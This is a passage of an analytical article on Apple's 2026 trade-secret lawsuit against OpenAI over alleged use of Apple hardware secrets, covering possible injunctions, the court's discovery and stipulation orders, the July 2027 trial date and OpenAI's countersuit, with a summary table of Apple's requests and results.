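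Sierra IP Law notes that a judge could still put protective conditions on someone's work, though not based only on what the person knows. In 2017 the self-driving car company Waymo accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of taking thousands of its files before he joined Uber. Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to keep him off its work on lidar, the laser sensors that help a car detect its surroundings, but didn't shut down Uber's self-driving programme. A similar order here might keep Liu off power circuits while letting him do other work at OpenAI.

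A launch ban is more realistic, because the DTSA doesn't rule one out. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), the Ninth Circuit approved an order that barred McCain for eight months from selling curly fries made with a disputed blade. McCain had hired a contractor who had also worked on Lamb-Weston's blade, and the order was meant to remove the head start McCain had gained.

Apple would need to show that its secrets gave OpenAI's device a similar head start, but in July it couldn't see how OpenAI had designed the device. A party that gets a preliminary injunction also normally has to provide security to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be wrong. The security for delaying a major product could be very large.

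Apple can still ask for more. Federal rules allow a judge's final judgment to include relief that the complaint didn't request, and request 13 leaves room for it. Lowenstein Sandler thinks discovery could lead Apple to seek broader orders than it can support now. Apple already went beyond the complaint's requests in August, when it asked to inspect OpenAI's devices and accounts, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit*.

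Apple also didn't request a seizure without warning, the DTSA's most drastic remedy. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can send federal officers to take property that contains a trade secret before the defendant knows about the case. The court must then hold a hearing within seven days, and anyone harmed by a wrongful seizure can sue for damages, according to PolicyRisk. Apple had written to OpenAI about its concerns in February, which would have made a surprise seizure difficult.

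### How an order could delay OpenAI's device

An order barring OpenAI from "using" Apple's secrets could delay a device even if the order didn't mention a launch. Suppose OpenAI's engineers chose a power circuit after running simulations on Apple's schematic. Before shipping the device, OpenAI might have to remove the circuit, have engineers who had never seen the schematic design a replacement, and test a new board. If the new board were larger, OpenAI might also have to change the case and then the factory's tools.

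The delay would depend on which secret OpenAI had used and how. If OpenAI had used Apple's presentation only to test its boards, it could change its test procedure and leave the design alone. If the device's case had Apple's metal finish, OpenAI could choose another finish, though changing it shortly before production might require new samples and possibly a new supplier. Even if nothing in the device came from Apple, OpenAI might lose time checking this.

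Commentators differ on how seriously a court order would affect OpenAI. In July Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, expected Apple to win "targeted preliminary relief", the Star-Telegram reported. It thought an order would require OpenAI to isolate disputed materials, preserve evidence and certify that it was complying, which could slow its hardware plans. Lowenstein Sandler described a wider range of outcomes, saying a broad order could restrict OpenAI's use of particular suppliers or of work by former Apple employees, and might force it to pause, rework or abandon parts of its hardware programme.

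Dyck went much further, predicting that OpenAI's hardware development would "likely be completely derailed". She suggested that OpenAI start again or change direction, which she said Uber did after Waymo sued it. But Uber settled with Waymo in February 2018 and kept developing self-driving cars until it agreed to sell that business in December 2020. Her prediction also seems premature, because Apple hasn't shown that the whole device depends on its secrets. Axios' *Litigation could pause OpenAI device plan* (2026) said the lawsuit could "derail or slow" the device, but noted that Apple's complaint offered little evidence that OpenAI had directed the alleged spying.

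Law professor Elizabeth Rowe told Daily Journal that an injunction matters so much because it could affect how quickly OpenAI gets a product to market. She also thought a ruling on the preliminary injunction could make a settlement more likely, since both sides would learn how the judge saw the case.

A permanent injunction matters more than usual in this case because the trial is due to start in July 2027, about a year after Apple sued. The median trade-secret case takes more than three years to reach trial, according to Biermann, and by then a device could be on its second or third version. In July 2026 a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said the company still expected to release its first device in 2027, the Star-Telegram reported. A verdict could therefore come just before or after the launch, when changing the design would be especially expensive.

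The lawsuit may slow OpenAI even without a court order. The same report said that Apple's engineers might now hesitate to interview at OpenAI, and that OpenAI's managers might avoid technical questions that could touch on Apple's secrets. Suppliers might also hesitate to take on more work for OpenAI if it put their larger contracts with Apple at risk. OpenAI's first device was already at an advanced stage of development, so these effects could affect its planned later devices more.

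## What had the court ordered by December 2026?

By December 2026, Apple had a court order barring the defendants from using its confidential information, and early access to some of their records. The court had not found that anyone stole anything. The two sides had agreed to the ban, so Judge Edward Davila did not have to rule on whether Apple was likely to win.

### What Apple asked for in August

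Apple filed two motions on 3 August. One was for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI using or soliciting Apple's confidential information, according to Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026). The ban on soliciting would stop interviewers from asking job candidates for more information, which a ban on using files that someone at OpenAI already has would not do.

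In the other motion, Apple asked to obtain documents and to depose key OpenAI employees and executives (question them under oath) ahead of the normal schedule, 9to5Mac reported.

OpenAI opposed the injunction on 31 August. It called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" and Apple's allegations a "witch hunt", as quoted in Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). But even if Apple's careless storage policies caused the whole problem, that wouldn't justify OpenAI using the files. OpenAI's better argument, which it repeated in an October filing quoted by Claims Journal, was that it had no use for Apple's secrets. That made it hard for OpenAI to object to the ban itself, so the main dispute left was over the cost and intrusion of searching its devices.

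### The discovery order of 13 October

Davila ruled on early discovery first, in docket entry 175. Discovery normally starts only after the two sides have met to plan it, so a party that wants it sooner generally has to show good cause. Davila wrote that courts have treated a risk that evidence will be destroyed as support for good cause, and he called Apple's worries about losing it "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

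According to Bot Mutiny, he ordered the defendants to hand over three kinds of material:

- Forensic images they had already collected. A forensic image is a complete copy of a device's storage, which can include traces of deleted files.
- Interview materials for people from Apple who applied to OpenAI's consumer hardware group, including its robotics team. Checklists and scripts count, and so do technical presentations that sum up an interview or mention Apple's technology.
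- Liu's LINE messages with Alyssa Peng from 1 January 2026 onwards.

The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five for anything they had already gathered for the lawsuit.

The interview documents could be the most useful of these to Apple. Its complaint quotes what OpenAI asked candidates to bring but not what they revealed, and a candidate's slides about an Apple part would help show that. But the order covers only candidates from Apple, so the documents wouldn't show whether OpenAI asked engineers from other companies for the same things.

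The start date for the LINE messages also helps Apple because it is three weeks before Liu left on 22 January. If he and Peng were already using LINE, messages from those weeks could show whether he was planning to keep reading Apple's files after he left.

Davila allowed Apple to depose Liu, Tan and Peng within 30 days of receiving all the responses, so its lawyers could read the documents before asking about them. He refused a fourth deposition for now. He also let Apple question OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and io through witnesses they choose to speak for them. One of the topics is the jobs and responsibilities of Tan, Liu, Peng and a person whose name is blacked out. This matters because Apple has to show whose acts count as OpenAI's, and it didn't say in the complaint which OpenAI organisation employs Liu or Tan.

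Apple wanted these depositions exempted from the usual limits, but Davila declined to promise that. Federal rules normally allow each side ten depositions without special permission, so Apple may have used up several of them early.

He refused to order early disclosure of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, which delayed Apple on the part of the case where it has the least evidence. Interview notes can show that information reached OpenAI, but Apple would expect to learn from OpenAI's engineering records whether that information reached a product.

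He also put off the requests that relied on the loose term "Apple Originated Information". He thought Apple's requests were still "quite broad" even after Apple had narrowed them, and that complying "would prove onerous".

### The hearing of 14 October

Davila had cancelled the next day's hearing on the discovery motion because he could decide it from the written arguments, but he still heard the injunction motion that day. So Apple had to argue for the injunction before receiving any of the documents he had just ordered. It relied on its own investigation and the MacBook that Liu's lawyers had returned.

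Judge Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, Claims Journal reported. His comment strongly suggested how he saw the evidence, but it wasn't a ruling, and judges sometimes change their minds after such comments.

He was less impressed by Apple's proposal to inspect every device and file store that contained its secrets, which he said sounded like a "huge ask". OpenAI had more than 400 former Apple employees, so a search that thorough could have covered much of its hardware team's work. It would also have shown OpenAI's own plans to a competitor's experts.

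Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit the inspections to a small number of people. He said OpenAI had "a few bad apples", not 400, and it knew who they were. This was a sensible way to get the inspection, but it fits badly with the complaint, where Apple calls OpenAI's hardware business "rotten to its core", and with Apple's August claim of misappropriation across the organisation. Apple could answer that a few people can do a lot of damage if one of them runs the hardware division.

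At the hearing, OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). Levytam reported that OpenAI also agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. My guess is that the 14 are Liu, Tan, Peng and the 11 additional people in Apple's August filing, but the matching number may be a coincidence.

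OpenAI gave up little by agreeing, if it has no use for Apple's information. It also avoided a written ruling that Apple was likely to win the case, which would have been unwelcome while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Apple got its restrictions within days and avoided an appeal, which the losing side can usually file before trial when a preliminary injunction is contested.

### What the defendants agreed to

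Apple and all the defendants signed a stipulation, an agreement that the court can turn into an order, on 15 October. Davila approved it the next day (docket 188). The Dispute Index describes its main terms:

- The defendants will not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential or trade-secret information.
- They will not destroy relevant evidence.
- They will give Apple's expert forensic images to inspect, taken from any employee's device or account that contains Apple information. They had 14 days to do this, until 30 October.

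Davila also declared Apple's motion for a preliminary injunction moot, meaning that it no longer needed a decision.

The stipulation does not resolve Apple's claims of theft. Davila did not find that any of Apple's information is a trade secret, that Liu or Tan took any, or that OpenAI used it. Agreeing not to do something isn't an admission of having done it, and companies often accept such terms to avoid a fight over an injunction.

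Davila's approval still gives Apple more protection than a promise from OpenAI alone would have, because someone who breaks a court order can be held in contempt. But Apple's November statement, which Tsai quotes, says the court ordered OpenAI to "stop" using Apple's information. That implies OpenAI was using it, and Davila left open whether it was.

The first term is broad because it covers confidential information as well as trade secrets, but The Dispute Index's account of the terms doesn't mention soliciting such information. An interviewer who got a secret battery design from a candidate would probably violate the ban on access. It is less clear whether an interviewer who asked for one and was refused would also violate it.

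The terms also don't require anyone to return Apple's property, redesign a device or move engineers to other work. This is fairly close to the "targeted" relief that Bloomberg Intelligence predicted in July, and falls far short of derailing OpenAI's hardware programme. The terms will most likely make OpenAI more cautious. An engineer who used to work at Apple now has to consider whether something she remembers is confidential, which is hard to tell from the wording.

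The inspection could help either side. If Apple's expert finds the circuit-board presentation on a device belonging to someone other than Liu, Apple would have evidence that his downloads reached the company. If the expert finds only old files that nobody has opened, that would support OpenAI's claim that people kept them by accident. But an image of a laptop can't show what its owner remembers, and images from a few people's devices provide little evidence about the other 400 or so people.

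### More discovery and a trial date

Later in October, Davila ordered further discovery, requiring OpenAI to give Apple more details of employees' use of devices and tools, and of recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026), published on 28 October. This may have followed from the requests he had put off two weeks earlier, since he had invited Apple to come back with a better definition. If "tools" includes AI systems, the order could also help show what Liu's AI agent did with Apple's schematic.

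On 28 October, Davila set the trial for 9 a.m. on 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*). His case management order also set earlier deadlines for discovery, motions and pretrial work. The two sides had less than nine months before trial to collect documents from several companies, question witnesses and argue over experts. The trial date could slip, particularly if they keep disputing what they must hand over.

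A July verdict also wouldn't settle everything. Apple's claims for damages against Liu belong in arbitration, unless both sides agree otherwise.

### OpenAI's allegations against Apple

Only hours before the hearing on 14 October, OpenAI alleged that the man who returned to Apple had sent about a hundred confidential files to personal accounts.

Apple said its policies prohibit the use of former employers' confidential information and that it had found nothing to substantiate the claim. It also called the filing an attempt to distract from evidence against OpenAI's employees, Claims Journal reported. The claim could still be true, although its timing looks convenient for OpenAI, which was about to face a judge who leaned towards Apple. A search of Apple's systems wouldn't necessarily turn up files in a personal account.

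On 27 November OpenAI made the allegation part of a countersuit. The countersuit contains 12 counterclaims, according to *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Suppliers and a Former Engineer's iCloud* (Pritchard, 2026). Faisal reported that their legal grounds include trade-secret theft under federal law, interference with contracts and unfair competition under California law.

OpenAI says the man, whom it calls "Employee X", sent himself the documents in the days before he left, and suggests that he may have taken the job in order to steal them, according to *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026). The dates don't support that suggestion, because sending files just before leaving is evidence only of what he intended at the end of his six months at OpenAI. He could have joined in good faith, decided to go back and then taken the files.

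OpenAI also says there is "no explanation for this other than the obvious one". Apple will quote that sentence back, because it accuses its own former employees of emailing themselves files as they left for OpenAI. If theft is the only explanation for the conduct OpenAI describes, OpenAI can't easily offer a more innocent one for the conduct Apple alleges. OpenAI can still distinguish people who only kept access to old shared folders, because they didn't send themselves anything.

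Apple denies using the rehired employee to get OpenAI's confidential information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). The denial leaves open whether he took files, and Apple might not know. OpenAI says Apple's lawyers have tried to delay handing over information about him. If so, that would be somewhat inconsistent with Apple's own request for early discovery.

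The second main allegation is about Apple's employment practices. OpenAI repeats its complaint about work files in personal iCloud accounts and adds a similar one about iMessage. It alleges that Apple keeps looking at former employees' accounts and can therefore "monitor and ensnare departing employees". OpenAI's lawyers compared Apple to the Hotel California, which guests can never leave.

Shultz thought the general premise might well be true but wasn't persuaded by OpenAI's defence of Tan and Liu. I think that's about right. The premise could explain how an ordinary employee ended up with Apple files at home, but not Liu's repeated downloads from Apple's network storage or a request to bring parts to an interview.

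It may matter more for how Apple got its evidence. Tan and Liu say in the same filing that some of the messages were personal and that Apple obtained them through unauthorised access. The messages OpenAI published in August suggest Apple could have found them on a colleague's Apple laptop, where Liu's account was still signed in after he left. Apple would presumably answer that it was searching its own computer. Even if Davila agreed with the defendants, the messages might still be admitted, because judges in civil cases don't automatically exclude improperly obtained evidence. Apple should also get the LINE conversations through the court, even if the messages it found itself are excluded.

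The countersuit also includes the claims about suppliers, which could be the slowest to resolve because they depend on what Apple told companies that may be abroad and may not want to talk. Davila can hold a separate trial on some of the counterclaims if they aren't ready by July. Inquisitr reported on the day of the filing that it wasn't yet known what damages or orders OpenAI was seeking.

The counterclaims are allegations, as were the claims in Apple's July complaint. The October stipulation restricts the use of Apple's information but not the use of OpenAI's.

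### Requested and obtained

The table compares Apple's main requests, from the complaint and the August motions, with what it had obtained.

| What Apple asked for | What it had obtained | How |
|---|---|---|
| A preliminary ban on using or disclosing its information | A ban on access, use and disclosure | Stipulation, 16 October; no injunction |
| A ban on soliciting its information | Not among the reported terms | – |
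| Preservation of evidence | Yes | Stipulation |
| Inspection of all devices and file stores holding its secrets | In part: forensic images, reportedly from 14 employees' devices | Stipulation |
| Early documents | In part: existing forensic images, interview materials, LINE messages, and later more on devices, tools and recruitment | Orders of 13 October and late October |
| OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power and batteries | Refused as early discovery; Apple can ask again in ordinary discovery | Order of 13 October |
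| Records of "Apple Originated Information" | Deferred; the late-October order may cover some of them | Order of 13 October |
| Early depositions | Permission to question Liu, Tan, Peng and the companies; a fourth person refused for now | Order of 13 October |
| Return of its property | Not among the reported terms, though Liu's lawyers handed over a MacBook in August | – |
| A permanent injunction and a declaration | Undecided | Trial due 19 July 2027 |
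| Damages, exemplary damages and legal fees | Undecided | Trial due 19 July 2027 |
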